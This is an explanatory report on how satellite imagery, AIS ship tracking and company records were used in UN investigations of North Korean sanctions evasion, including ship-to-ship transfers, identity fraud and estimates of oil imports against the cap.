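# Commercial satellite imagery and ship tracking in North Korea sanctions investigations, and what they imply for finding undeclared data centers

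## What did the sanctions forbid, and how could anyone check?

North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within days. It passed more resolutions after further tests. By the end of 2017, the sanctions covered most of North Korea's exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and capped the oil it could buy. Every UN member state has to apply the sanctions, but North Korea rejects them, and UN staff cannot watch ships unload in its ports. From 2009 to 2024, a small UN Panel of Experts on North Korea (the Panel) investigated violations. It worked from outside the country, using satellite images, radio signals from ships, company records and whatever information governments chose to share.

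### Coal, oil and transfers at sea

Until August 2017, North Korea could still export limited amounts of coal "for livelihood purposes", according to UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches*. Resolution 2371 banned these exports after North Korea launched two long-range missiles in July. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), so China and Russia, which later disputed much of the Panel's evidence, both voted for the ban. Russian coal may still pass through the North Korean port of Rajin on its way to other countries, so a coal ship leaving Rajin is, by itself, much weaker evidence of a violation than one leaving any other North Korean port.

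Ships can also transfer cargo at sea. Two ships tie up side by side, and the crews pump oil through a hose or lift coal across with a crane. Paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)*, adopted that September, requires every state to prohibit its nationals, companies and flagged ships from taking part in such a transfer with a North Korean-flagged vessel. The ban covers any goods going to or from North Korea, in any quantity, which makes it the easiest of these rules to apply to a photograph. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), the title under which the UN publishes the Panel's reports, recounts that in 2018 the Panel asked the companies behind two tankers why their ships had been alongside North Korean ones. Both said they had been supplying drinking water, and the Panel replied that the resolution prohibits all such transfers.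 However, the paragraph does not cover a transfer between two foreign-flagged tankers, even if one of them then heads for North Korea.

That last leg falls under the oil rule. Resolution 2375 had limited North Korea to 2 million barrels of refined petroleum products a year, and three months later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* cut this to 500,000. At roughly eight barrels to the ton, that is about 62,500 tons, or a dozen loads for a small 5,000-ton tanker. Paragraph 5 bans the supply of these products but lets states supply them up to the cap if they report each month's amount and the parties to the deal to the Council's North Korea sanctions committee (the 1718 Committee), and if nobody linked to the weapons programmes is involved. On a plain reading, a delivery that no state reports is a breach even if the year's total is below the cap.

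The committee's secretary adds up the reported amounts and warns all states when the total reaches 75 and then 90 percent of the cap. At 95 percent, the secretary tells them to stop deliveries until January. The total includes only what sellers declare, so it leaves out smuggled oil. The main dispute over the cap became whether other evidence could replace a declaration.

On the high seas, a navy can inspect a suspect ship only with the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. If that state refuses, it must send the ship to a port for inspection, and if it doesn't, the committee can consider blacklisting the ship. The rules are stricter in port, where resolution 2397 requires a state to seize and inspect any ship that it reasonably believes took part in the forbidden trade. Smugglers therefore had good reason to trade at sea and avoid ports where they might be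 inspected.

### Where the ships went

Most of the traffic in the Panel's shipping cases began or ended at Nampo, a port on North Korea's west coast near the mouth of the Taedong River, downstream from Pyongyang. A barrage closes the river mouth, and ships using the coal piers behind it, at Nampo, Taean and Songnim, must pass through a lock gate, which makes the gate a convenient place to look for them in satellite images. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) describes a barge that was outside the Nampo lock gate, full of coal, on 19 July 2019 and anchored in the Yangtze River in China two weeks later with the coal still aboard.

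Tankers at Nampo's Marine Import Terminal moor at buoys and pump fuel ashore through underwater pipelines, so a tanker moored at a buoy is very probably unloading.

Much of that fuel had changed hands several hundred nautical miles to the south, in the East China Sea, the crowded water between the Chinese coast, Taiwan and southern Japan. In 2019, for example, the Chinese-flagged tanker Yun Hong 8 took on fuel there from two foreign suppliers. After six of those transfers, it called at Nampo within two to eight days. The coal trade shifted location more. In 2018 most coal transfers took place in the Gulf of Tonkin, between Vietnam and southern China, but by summer 2019 barges were carrying coal straight to three ports in Hangzhou Bay, south of Shanghai.

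North Korean coal ships also anchored at Ningbo-Zhoushan, a vast Chinese port and island anchorage on the southern side of the mouth of Hangzhou Bay. Tankers in the oil trade sheltered in Sansha Bay, a nearly enclosed inlet farther south in Fujian province. Foreign patrols cannot follow a ship into another state's territorial waters, and the UN Panel of Experts noted in 2020 that suspect vessels had begun to enter such waters for that reason.

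### What a ship broadcasts

Large ships carry a radio transmitter called the Automatic Identification System, or AIS, originally meant to prevent collisions. It takes the ship's position from a satellite-navigation receiver and broadcasts it, along with the ship's course, speed and identity, every few seconds while the ship is moving and every few minutes at anchor. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcasts.

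The signal travels in a nearly straight line, so the curve of the Earth prevents a shore station from receiving it from ships more than perhaps 40 nautical miles away, or somewhat farther if the antenna stands on a hill. Satellites pick up signals from ships beyond that range. A satellite in low orbit can receive signals from an area thousands of kilometres wide, but in busy water the messages of many ships arrive at the same instant and make each other unreadable. Commercial firms such as Windward, whose data the Panel used, combine shore and satellite reception to plot a ship's track on a map.

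An AIS gap, a period in which no receiver picks up the ship, may mean that the crew switched the set off, that someone jammed it, or only that the ship was out of range or its signal was lost in noise. The length of the gap helps to tell these apart. The tanker Sen Lin 01 had a gap of more than ten months from December 2018. Bad reception is unlikely to last that long, and safety rules require a ship to keep its AIS on. But the gap did not show that the tanker had gone to North Korea. That evidence came from a Member State (the Panel's label for a government that supplied evidence and usually stayed unnamed), which reported at least 15 calls at Nampo between January and July 2019.

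AIS has no means of checking that a broadcast is true, either. The crew type in the name and numbers, and a dishonest crew can type in others. This matters because investigators lean on a few identifiers that differ a good deal in how firmly they stick to a ship:

| Identifier | Who issues it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The state that registers the ship | Changes with each new registration |
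| MMSI, a nine-digit radio identity | The flag state | Changes with the flag, and may pass to another ship |
| IMO number, a seven-digit ship number | A company acting for the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency | Meant to stay with the hull for life |

A ship's flag determines which country's law governs it at sea and which country can consent to a boarding. Some countries, known as flags of convenience, register foreign-owned ships for a fee and supervise them loosely. In a 2018 survey by the UN Panel of Experts, none of the flag-of-convenience states that replied were monitoring their own ships' AIS signals.

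The IMO number is the identifier to follow because it stays the same when a ship's name and flag change. Belize removed the tanker Wan Heng 11 from its register in February 2018 after a transfer with a North Korean tanker, and in June the ship took on a North Korean identity as the Kum Jin Gang. The Panel could still list it under the same IMO number, 8791667. This method fails for vessels that never had an IMO number, such as the barges that carried coal to Hangzhou Bay in 2019, which had only MMSIs.

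### What a satellite sees

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight. They produce the most readable images but need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes, which works at night and through cloud. In a radar image, a steel ship appears as a bright shape on dark water, without colour or lettering. Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off. They also work in the dark, but cloud blocks them, and their images are much coarser than good optical ones.

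An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 3 metres, a 100-metre tanker is about 33 pixels long, which is enough to notice it and estimate its size. At 50 centimetres, it is 200 pixels long, and an analyst can start comparing its deck pipes and the shape of its bridge with pictures of known ships. Reading a ship's name generally takes a camera on an aircraft or another ship, because names are on the sides and stern and a satellite looks down from above.

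Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's passes over the same place, and at sea it matters at least as much as sharpness. Suppose a satellite photographs a patch of the East China Sea once every 24 hours, and a transfer there takes four hours. If the transfer is equally likely to start at any time of day, the chance that the satellite passes during it is 4/24, or one in six. If cloud hides the sea half the time, the chance of photographing the transfer falls to one in twelve. At that rate, there is a 42 percent chance that the satellite would miss all of ten such transfers.

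Even this is generous. Optical satellites usually cross a given place at about the same hour each day, while smugglers can choose when to make a transfer. The Panel repeatedly found transfers taking place at night, when ordinary optical satellites can't photograph them. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but the satellite still has to be overhead at the right moment. The sharpest satellites also photograph narrow strips, mostly where a customer has requested images, so somebody has to guess the right patch of sea beforehand.

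Ports are far easier to monitor by satellite. If a ship stays at Nampo for three days, daily passes give three chances to photograph it. With even odds of clear weather each day, the chance of at least one usable image is seven in eight. In late 2019 the UN Panel of Experts itself counted coal ships at Nampo and Songnim in images from the American satellite company Planet Labs. It counted ships only when an image existed and the view was clear enough, and called the result a very conservative estimate. Such a count is a minimum because it misses ships that came and went under cloud.

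### The Panel and the 1718 Committee

The 1718 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, consists of all 15 members of the Security Council and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A member can also block a proposal more quietly by placing a "hold" on it, normally for up to six months, with three more in extraordinary circumstances, according to the *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The committee's main tool against a ship is to put it on the sanctions list. Depending on the measures the committee chooses, ports must then turn the ship away and its flag state must remove it from the register. The committee listed 27 ships on 30 March 2018.

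The Panel worked under the committee's direction. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)* created it with up to seven experts, and by 2018 it had eight: one from each of the Council's five permanent members, and one each from Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Only one was an expert in maritime transport. The Panel gathered and analysed information, reported on breaches and recommended action. The resolution gave it no right to enter any country, including North Korea, and no power to compel anyone to answer its questions. It only "urges" states and other parties to cooperate.

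In practice, the Panel wrote many letters, and some eventually got answers. Indonesia detained the North Korean ship Wise Honest with 25,500 tons of coal around 1 April 2018. The Panel wrote in June and August, and Indonesia's account of the inspection arrived in September. Sierra Leone had still not answered several letters about a tanker under its flag when the Panel published its 2019 report. Where a government allowed it, the experts could board a seized ship. On some coal ships, they found that the owners had tricked the International Maritime Organization into issuing new IMO numbers, a deception no satellite would have detected.

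The Panel could not punish anyone. In its 2020 report, it recommended 14 tankers for the sanctions list, two of them for at least the second time, but the decision lay with a committee in which China and Russia each had a veto.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the resolution that would have extended the Panel's mandate, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024). The mandate expired on 30 April 2024, which left the sanctions and the committee in place without investigators, and eleven governments have since tried to fill that gap with a monitoring team outside the UN, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026).

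## How do investigators identify a ship that hides its name?

A tanker's crew can switch off its AIS, type in another ship's identification numbers and paint a new name on the stern, but making every trace of the ship match is much harder. *Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a study for the American non-profit C4ADS, sorts those traces into three groups: what the registers record about a ship, what it broadcasts, and what it looks like. Investigators look for mismatches among the three.

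The Panel's cases mostly followed the same order:

1. Something draws attention to a ship. It may be a photograph from a Member State, a long AIS gap, a tip, or a meeting with a tanker already under suspicion.
2. The investigators pull the AIS history of the ship, and of any other ship that has used the same name or numbers.
3. They look for a satellite image of the place where AIS puts the ship, taken at about the same time, to see whether a ship of the right size was there.
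4. They compare the hull and deck in the image with older photographs of known ships.
5. They look up the flag, the registered owner and the manager, and try to find out who is behind those companies.
6. They write to the owners, the oil traders and the flag state, and check the answers against everything else.
7. They state how sure they are, usually with a word such as "suspected", "possible" or "likely".

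Analysts comparing hulls give little weight to paint. Boling and colleagues point out that a crew can repaint a name at sea or spread a tarpaulin over part of the deck, but moving the deck pipes or lengthening the hull usually takes a shipyard. Length and breadth are therefore useful measurements, although the International Maritime Organization's records often leave them blank. Detecting small differences also requires sharp images. The Kingsway, a blacklisted tanker, is 107.2 metres long, about 5 metres more than the supposed length of the ship whose identity it was using in mid-2018. That difference spans ten pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels, but less than two in one with 3-metre pixels, which is too little to rely on.

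### The Yuk Tung and its twin

On 30 March 2018 the 1718 Committee blacklisted the tanker Yuk Tung and its owner, after a transfer to a North Korean tanker that January. On 28 October the Yuk Tung met another tanker, the Ocean Explorer, and took on 57,623 barrels of oil worth about $5.7 million. That was more than a tenth of the amount North Korea is allowed to import in a year. The UN Panel of Experts called the case the most sophisticated identity fraud it had yet found involving North Korea.

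A Member State reported the meeting on 11 November and supplied an image of the two tankers. The Panel then checked the tracking records and found that the Yuk Tung had been broadcasting since at least 22 May as the Maika, a supposedly Panama-flagged tanker with the IMO number 9033969. An IMO number should belong to only one ship, and this one was registered to a different tanker, the Comoros-flagged Hika. When the broadcasts began in the East China Sea, the Hika was anchored off Lomé in West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away.

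The Hika then left the Gulf of Guinea in late July on its last voyage, and on 9 October it reached a beach at Chittagong in Bangladesh, where breakers cut up old ships. When the "Maika" took on its oil, the Hika, the real holder of its number, had been aground for 19 days. The scrapping records therefore ruled out the most natural excuse, that the Maika was simply the Hika under a new name. Somebody may have planned that excuse, because on its way to Bangladesh the Hika had changed its broadcast name to Mahika, one letter away from Maika. The Panel was investigating whether the owners of the two ships had colluded.

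An image of the hull, normally the most useful evidence at this point, could not distinguish the Yuk Tung from the Hika, because the same yard had built both in the same year to the same design, with the same tonnage and equipment. An analyst who compared the "Maika" with old photographs of the Hika would have found a perfect match. The hull's shape narrowed the choice to these two ships, and the scrapping date ruled out the Hika. Images from another Member State showed the repainting: the letters "YT" had disappeared from the circle on the ship's funnel, and the stern now bore the Maika's name and IMO number.

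The Panel found that the Yuk Tung's false broadcast triggered no alert from flag states, commercial tracking platforms or other shipping services. One reason is that people who screened ships for sanctions risk had learned to look for gaps in AIS broadcasts, and the Yuk Tung was broadcasting. The way AIS works may be another. Boling and colleagues explain that every position message contains the MMSI but not necessarily the IMO number, so it is natural to join up a ship's positions by MMSI. If the "Maika" had an MMSI of its own, a tracking platform would have shown two ordinary-looking tracks for two different ships, and only a search for duplicate IMO numbers would have caught the fraud.

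The ship's papers were false too. The Yuk Tung had a certificate of registry from Equatorial Guinea, but it claimed a different flag on AIS, and the ship whose IMO number it was using had a third. A careful trader might have noticed the mismatch. Equatorial Guinea never told the Panel whether the certificate was forged or obtained by deceit. The certificate named a Seychelles company as the shipowner, care of a ship-management firm in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The firm told the Panel that it had set up the company for a "Mr. Lai" and was no longer in contact with him.

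The Panel learned more by writing to the oil traders. Hin Leong, the region's leading oil trader, had agreed to sell the cargo to another Singapore company, Yuantai. People claiming to represent Golden Luxury, a company registered in Belize, had approached Yuantai to buy the cargo. Golden Luxury's address appeared to be inside a Taiwanese shipyard, and its papers suggested that the final customer was a building-materials firm in the United Arab Emirates. Golden Luxury did not answer the Panel. Hin Leong and Yuantai let the Panel see their records, and the Panel accepted that Hin Leong had not known whom it was supplying. The Panel also noted that Hin Leong had not adopted a contract clause requiring proof of final delivery, which the Panel had recommended to the company five months before the transfer.

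No bank record or independent document showed where the oil went after it entered the Yuk Tung's tanks. Because both the ship and its owner were on the sanctions list, the Panel could call the transfer prohibited without tracing the oil further. But the evidence for the ship's identity is much stronger than the evidence that the oil reached North Korea.

### The Ever Glory's denial

Governments supplied the key images in the Yuk Tung case. In a February 2023 case, however, the UN Panel of Experts relied mainly on commercial data, company letters and a public social media video.

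In January, a tanker that the Panel calls "Supplier Ship X" loaded the oil at Mailiao, a port on Taiwan's west coast. Around 21 January, it transferred 4,100 tons, worth about $4 million, to the Ever Glory, a Sierra Leone-flagged tanker. The Ever Glory waited near Kaohsiung until 17 February, then sailed south and met a ship that was broadcasting as the Shunli. That ship went back to Sansha Bay in China, turned north, and reached North Korean waters around 13 March.

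The real Shunli had been scrapped in 2021. The Panel identified the ship using its name as the Diamond 8, a tanker it had been reporting on for several years. The Diamond 8 had flown the North Korean flag since August 2021 under the name Nam Dae Bong, but the International Maritime Organization's website did not show this until 2023. Any transfer with a North Korean-flagged ship is a sanctions breach, whatever the cargo, so the Panel mainly had to show that the Ever Glory had been alongside the Diamond 8.

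Tracks from Windward, a ship-tracking firm, showed the two ships converging, and a Planet Labs satellite image showed them side by side. The Panel overlaid the AIS positions on the image to identify each ship.

In letters to the Panel, Kindom Honor, the Ever Glory's registered owner, first said that the ship had loaded 4,000 tons of diesel north of the Philippines in early January for a customer in Fujian. After further questions, it withdrew this account and said that the Philippine fuel had been of poor quality, so it had bought from the company behind Supplier Ship X instead. That company had already told the Panel about the sale, so only Kindom Honor's second account matched the evidence.

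When asked which ship had received the oil, Kindom Honor said the two vessels had met at night and the captain had not recorded the other ship's identity. It added that nobody on either ship spoke Korean. It insisted that the Ever Glory had never met the Diamond 8 or berthed alongside any vessel called Shunli.

The video contradicted this. It showed the Ever Glory and the Shunli alongside each other, and the Panel dates it to 19 February. The Panel checked the footage against the AIS tracks. It also found that the language of the post matched the nationality of the Ever Glory's crew, which suggests that a crew member filmed the video. The Panel concluded only that the material was "consistent with" its assessment that the two ships had berthed together in mid-February.

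The video is good evidence that the Ever Glory met a ship using the name Shunli. It does not show where the oil went or that the Shunli was the Diamond 8. That identification depends on the Panel's earlier work on the ship's false identities. On its map of the voyage, the Panel used dotted lines where it had to project the route.

The letters were also more useful when the Panel compared them. A month later, another tanker, the Midas, made a similar transfer in the Taiwan Strait. Its owner used the same law firm as Kindom Honor, copied the same ship-management company into its letters and described its checks in similar terms. Both owners said the fuel was for Chinese fishing vessels, and neither could document it. When the Panel asked the Midas's owner for its messages with the broker, the owner replied that the broker did not know how to use a smartphone. The owner also said the Midas had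 passed on 1,000 tons of diesel, but the invoice for its cargo was for about 1,800 tons, and a Member State believed that the same amount had later gone to a North Korean tanker.

### The same ship without a UN mandate

By then, private investigators had already studied the Diamond 8 at length. *Black Gold* (Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of C4ADS and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, traced the tanker's movements through the first half of 2020. The investigators had no power to demand answers, and they worked from AIS data, satellite images, port and company records, and what the Panel and governments had already published.

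Investigators found three occasions on which the Diamond 8 may have loaded oil from another tanker near Taiwan. For the February voyage, the evidence is strongest for the delivery. A satellite image from 31 January shows the Diamond 8 empty at Ningde in China. On 16 February, AIS placed it close to the Ever Grandeur, a large Panama-flagged tanker, off Kaohsiung. The Diamond 8's signal vanished in the Yellow Sea on 20 February, and three days later a satellite photographed the ship outside Nampo, low in the water and so probably full. An image published by the Panel shows it at the Nampo oil terminal on 27 February. But the claim that the oil came from the Ever Grandeur rests on AIS positions.

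Port records show that the tanker Super Star loaded 36,200 tons of diesel at Mailiao. AIS data place it and the Diamond 8 together for several hours on 1 May, and a satellite image shows two hulls side by side, about 183 and 114 metres long. The Diamond 8 then seems to have spent weeks in the East China Sea, where it may have met another tanker, before it next appears in a 30 May image of a Nampo shipyard. Nobody can be sure that any oil it took from the Super Star is the oil that reached North Korea.

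In June the Diamond 8 sailed towards the Super Star again, and its signal disappeared for 13 hours. A satellite image from that period shows the Super Star beside a vessel that "appears to be" the Diamond 8.

Byrne and colleagues label all three meetings "possible" transfers, which seems about right. They also looked for innocent explanations. In June 2017, when the same tanker was called the Royal Ace, it loaded fuel in the Russian Far East and declared that it was going to Kaohsiung. Instead it sailed into North Korean waters and stayed for about two days. Ships do sometimes take shelter from storms in this way, so the team checked the weather records and found no bad weather. (The Security Council had not yet capped refined oil at that point, so the visit is evidence of an old connection rather than of a breach of the cap.)

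The evidence about the people behind the tanker is weaker. Winson Group, a large oil trader based in Singapore, reportedly operated the Diamond 8 under an earlier name until 2016. The investigators argue that later personal and company connections link the tanker to Winson's circle, and describe the group as an apparent "key node" in North Korea's fuel supply. Winson strongly denies this, according to Global Trade Review's *Singapore oil trader denies alleged role in sanctioned North Korean trade*. The tanker's reported history and these connections are good reasons to ask questions, but they don't establish who was selling the oil in 2020.

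### What a gap, a photograph or a registry entry leaves open

Jamming, poor reception and faulty equipment can make a ship seem to go silent, and so can bad weather, as *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* (2024) notes. Recent data help show how long a gap must be to look unusual. In *Pairing AIS with RF*, Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) examined cargo ships broadcasting off the United States in January 2024. After they removed slow-moving ships and tracks with implausible speeds, 99 percent of the intervals between messages were shorter than about nine minutes. A 13-hour gap is extraordinary by that standard, but the comparison is only a rough guide because reception is probably better along the American coast than in much of the East China Sea.

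Even a deliberate gap in a ship's AIS signal may conceal a violation that has nothing to do with North Korea. One oil supplier told the UN Panel of Experts that brokers had asked him at least twice in 2017 to turn off his ship's AIS. The brokers represented tankers that served fishing fleets, and the aim was to hide illegal fishing in protected Chinese waters.

A photograph of two ships side by side also doesn't show what is in the hoses. How low a tanker sits in the water helps to show whether it is full, but not what it is carrying. That uncertainty matters little for the UN ban on transfers with North Korean ships, but it can matter a great deal in a criminal court. The tanker Polaris bought fuel in Taiwan in 2018 and was photographed apparently making transfers with the North Korean tanker Myong Ryu 1. Prosecutors charged six people with making false customs declarations. They alleged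 at least 21 other transfers at sea and sales of up to 92,000 tons of oil. Byrne and colleagues recount that the court acquitted all six in October 2020 because it found too little evidence that they had been selling fuel to North Korea.

A registry entry reliably shows only the name that somebody gave the registrar. The registered owner is often an offshore company that exists to own a single ship. Byrne and colleagues found that most of the tankers that delivered directly to North Korea from 2019 onward belonged to recently formed Hong Kong companies. These companies often had no real office, and many of their directors came from small villages in China and had no visible background in oil or shipping. These directors may well be stand-ins. An investigator who has traced the ship this far often knows little more than which company to write to.

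Evidence is most useful when each piece establishes a different fact. AIS data can place one ship near another, an image can show that the hulls touched, and an invoice can show what was on board. Ten AIS gaps in a row would be more suspicious than one, but they still would not reveal the cargo.

### Can software find the ships that do not broadcast?

All of this work begins with a lead, and researchers have been trying to produce leads automatically. In the basic method, software marks every ship in a radar image, removes those whose AIS broadcasts match their positions, and lists the rest.

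Some ships on the list will be legal, because small vessels need not carry AIS. The main international threshold is 300 gross tons, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The system in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) therefore also estimates size. It finds each ship in the radar image, estimates its length, width and type, and looks up the tonnage of similar ships in a database. A ship is suspicious if its estimated tonnage is above the threshold and no AIS broadcast matches it.

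On sharp radar images, with pixels of 0.5 to 3 metres, the system's length estimates were off by 7.6 percent on average. On a small test set with 10-metre pixels, the average error rose to 18 percent for length and 58 percent for tonnage. A tanker big enough to carry a few thousand tons of fuel is so far above 300 gross tons that even a large error will rarely make it appear to be below that threshold. Errors matter more when identifying a particular ship. For a tanker the size of the Kingsway, 7.6 percent is about 8 metres, which is more than the 5-metre difference between its length and that of its false identity.

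Investigators can also use the radio signals from ships' communication and navigation equipment, which satellites can pick up at night and through cloud, even when the AIS is off. The signals give a position to within about a kilometre but not a name, so analysts must match each one to a ship's AIS track or conclude that it belongs to a ship with no track. Grimm and colleagues tested a simple rule, which favours the track closest in space and time, against a more elaborate statistical model. When there was more than one candidate, the rule chose the right ship in 90 percent of cases and the model in 86 percent. The rule was also better at finding ships that were not broadcasting AIS. Given one signal from such a ship and one from a broadcasting ship, it ranked the first as more suspicious about 90 percent of the time.

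Those results come from simulated signals, because the companies that collect real ones do not publish them. The researchers also split the tracks beforehand wherever there was a gap of more than about nine minutes, so none of the tracks they tested contained a long gap. Real data would probably be harder. An error of a kilometre is also a serious handicap when two tankers are tied together, which is the moment that matters most in these investigations.

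Other work is at an earlier stage. In *DarkVesselNet*, Sharma (2026) proposes a system that would combine radar, optical images and AIS gaps and explain each suspicion, but so far has tested only whether the software's components work. *Cross-modal Ship Re-Identification via Optical and SAR Imagery* (2025) studies how to recognise the same ship in optical and radar images. Following a ship continuously by satellite is not yet practical, because satellite video lasts only tens of seconds before the satellite moves on, and images from satellites that stay over one spot are too coarse to identify ships precisely.

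Better detection would help, but it may not be the main bottleneck. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published in 2024, compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records. It found that 21 to 30 percent of the activity of cargo ships, tankers and other non-fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. By the study's figures, that is roughly 7,000 to 11,000 vessels at any moment. Byrne and colleagues counted at least 13 foreign-flagged tankers that had delivered oil to North Korea since 2019. When those tankers were not broadcasting, a perfect detector would list them among thousands of other vessels, and investigators would still need a reason to pick them out. The Yuk Tung would probably not have been on the list, because it was broadcasting.

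## How many barrels of oil did North Korea import?

The Panel could give the size of the Yuk Tung's cargo to the barrel, which was unusual. For most deliveries, investigators had at best a satellite image of a tanker at a North Korean port, with no invoice or measurement of the oil. Because the cap is set in barrels, governments that wanted to show a breach had to estimate how much oil the tankers carried. Their estimates for 2018 to 2020 put imports above the yearly limit even if every tanker arrived only a third full. The estimates for 2022 and 2023 exceed the limit only if the tankers were, on average, more than half full, which is likely, though the images don't show it.

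### From port calls to barrels

The United States sent the Panel an estimate in July 2018. Dozens of other governments put their names to later ones, which used the same method. For each tanker that arrived, they multiplied three numbers:

barrels delivered = deadweight tonnage × laden fraction × barrels per ton

They then added up the results. Deadweight tonnage is the total weight a ship can carry, including its own fuel, stores, ballast and crew, so even a full tanker's cargo weighs somewhat less. The laden fraction is the share of that tonnage assumed to be cargo, and the last term converts weight into volume.

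In October 2022, 52 governments sent the 1718 Committee a letter that shows the method ship by ship. The UN Panel of Experts published it the following March. The tanker Pu Ryong, for example, has a deadweight tonnage of 2,889. At 90 percent laden, it would carry 2,600 tons, or about 19,500 barrels at the letter's conversion rate of 7.5 barrels per ton. At 30 percent laden, the same visit would add only 6,500 barrels.

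The method treats a tanker's arrival as a delivery mainly because of where the tankers go. The Marine Import Terminal at Nampo has unloading equipment, large storage tanks and rail lines to carry the fuel inland, and one government told the UN Panel of Experts that the port's oil facilities were built mainly to receive refined products. Tankers can unload there at a pier or at the buoys. Nampo was never the only port, and in 2020 larger foreign tankers also began delivering to others, such as Songnim, so analysts who watched only Nampo would have missed some of the oil.

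### How wrong could each number be?

Like the UN Panel of Experts' count of coal ships, the count of tanker arrivals misses some visits. Missing a visit by a larger tanker can leave more oil out of the estimate. According to the Panel, the Diamond 8 could carry roughly eight times as much as the Saebyol, one of the busiest North Korean tankers.

Other errors push the count up. A tanker may enter port for repairs, like the Sen Lin 01, which a satellite photographed in a dry dock at Nampo in August 2019. An analyst may also count one long visit as two. The best protection against double counting is evidence of what the ship did between sightings. In August 2020 the tanker Heng Rong was outside the Nampo lock gate on the 6th and again, laden, on the 23rd. The UN Panel of Experts recorded a ship-to-ship transfer by the tanker in the Yellow Sea on the 15th, which makes a second cargo much more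 believable.

The 2022 table is less certain, because it may count some deliveries twice. It lists deliveries by the Pu Ryong on 3 and 11 March, and by the Song Won on 3 and 14 March. The tankers could have made such quick returns, because by then North Korean tankers were often collecting oil from foreign ships in North Korea's own exclusive economic zone. But tankers also waited in quarantine outside the lock gates before unloading, which gave satellites more chances to photograph the same cargo twice.

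If every return within 16 days was a repeat sighting, the count falls from 45 deliveries to 41. The top estimate then drops from 792,000 barrels to 725,000, still far above the cap, but the estimate at 60 percent laden drops from 528,000 barrels to 483,000, just below it. There is no evidence that all four were mistakes. The governments supplied an image for each delivery, and a second image of the ship loading would be a better way to check than any change to the formula.

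In late July 2020, North Korea apparently closed Nampo to foreign ships because of the pandemic, and its own tankers met them just outside the lock gate. This created another risk of double counting, because an analyst could count the same fuel once when the foreign tanker arrived and again when the North Korean tanker carried it into port.

The largest source of uncertainty by far is how full the tankers were. The 52 governments calculated totals assuming that every tanker was 90, 60 or 30 percent full, so their highest total is exactly three times their lowest. They did not try to estimate each ship's load from how low it sat in the water. Earlier estimates used about 33, 50 and 90 percent.

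The governments thought it "highly likely" that the tankers were 90 percent full. Fuel is scarce in North Korea, and every voyage burns some and risks interception, so a captain has good reason to fill the tanks before going home. That argument is sensible, but smugglers can't always choose how much they buy. The Yun Hong 8 used two suppliers, and the Midas's owner claimed to have passed on only part of its cargo. The owner's account was not very credible, but a supplier can plainly sell part of a load. A crew may also cut a transfer short when a patrol aircraft appears. A fleet average of 90 percent therefore looks a little high, while 30 percent would mean that crews ran these risks month after month for mostly empty ships.

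### The argument over tons and barrels

A ton of gasoline fills more barrels than a ton of heavy fuel oil. The UN Panel of Experts cited industry figures ranging from 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for gasoline, with 8.0 for a typical mix of products. The UN Security Council set the cap on refined products in barrels without giving a conversion rate. Its separate limit on crude oil is "4 million barrels or 525,000 tons", or 7.62 barrels per ton, and the Panel used that crude oil rate in its own calculation of the 2019 sales.

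Choosing 8.0 barrels per ton instead of 7.62 changes an estimate by about 5 percent, while the laden fraction can change it by a factor of three. The 52 governments chose a rate lower than the Committee's general rate by then, 7.98, which weakened their case. At the Committee's rate, their top figure for 2022 would have been about 843,000 barrels instead of 792,000.

The rate mattered more for the sales that China and Russia declared. They were the only countries reporting any, and they reported in tons. For 2019 China declared 22,739 tons and Russia declared 30,886 tons up to the end of November:

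| Barrels per ton | Declared sales in 2019, in barrels | Share of the cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6.4 (all residual fuel oil) | 343,000 | 69% |
| 7.62 (the crude oil rate) | 409,000 | 82% |
| 8.0 (a typical mix) | 429,000 | 86% |
| 8.4 (all gasoline) | 450,000 | 90% |

With any realistic mix of products, declared sales alone would have passed 75 percent of the cap in 2019, the point at which the Committee's secretary has to send the first warning. But without an agreed conversion rate, the Committee could not determine what share of the cap those sales had used, according to GPIL's *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council*, part of a University of Bonn record of German practice in international law.

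Forty-three governments converted the tons of oil declared for early 2020 into barrels, at about 7.98 barrels per ton. China and Russia replied that the calculation had no proper basis because the Committee had not agreed on a conversion rate. The Committee had no agreed rate, but both countries were members and could have agreed to one. Christoph Heusgen, Germany's ambassador and the Committee's chair at the time, took the matter to the full Security Council on 17 November 2020, according to Security Council Report. Germany accused China and Russia of preventing the Committee from determining whether North Korea had broken the cap, Malay Mail (2020) reported.

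In January 2021, the Committee agreed on conversion rates for five types of product and a "product basket" rate for reports that don't specify the fuel, according to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate that can help squeeze North Korean nuke*. The Committee also converted the earlier Chinese and Russian reports. This settled how to count the declared oil but did not resolve the dispute over undeclared deliveries.

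### The estimates from 2018 to 2023

The estimates cover different parts of each year. The number of deliveries alone is a poor guide to volume because the ships varied widely in size. Where a government gave only a multiple of the cap, the table lists that multiple.

| Period | Deliveries counted | Tankers 30–33% laden | Tankers 90% laden | Declared sales |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 18 August 2018 | 148 | Above the cap, according to the United States | Above the cap, according to the United States | Below the cap in July |
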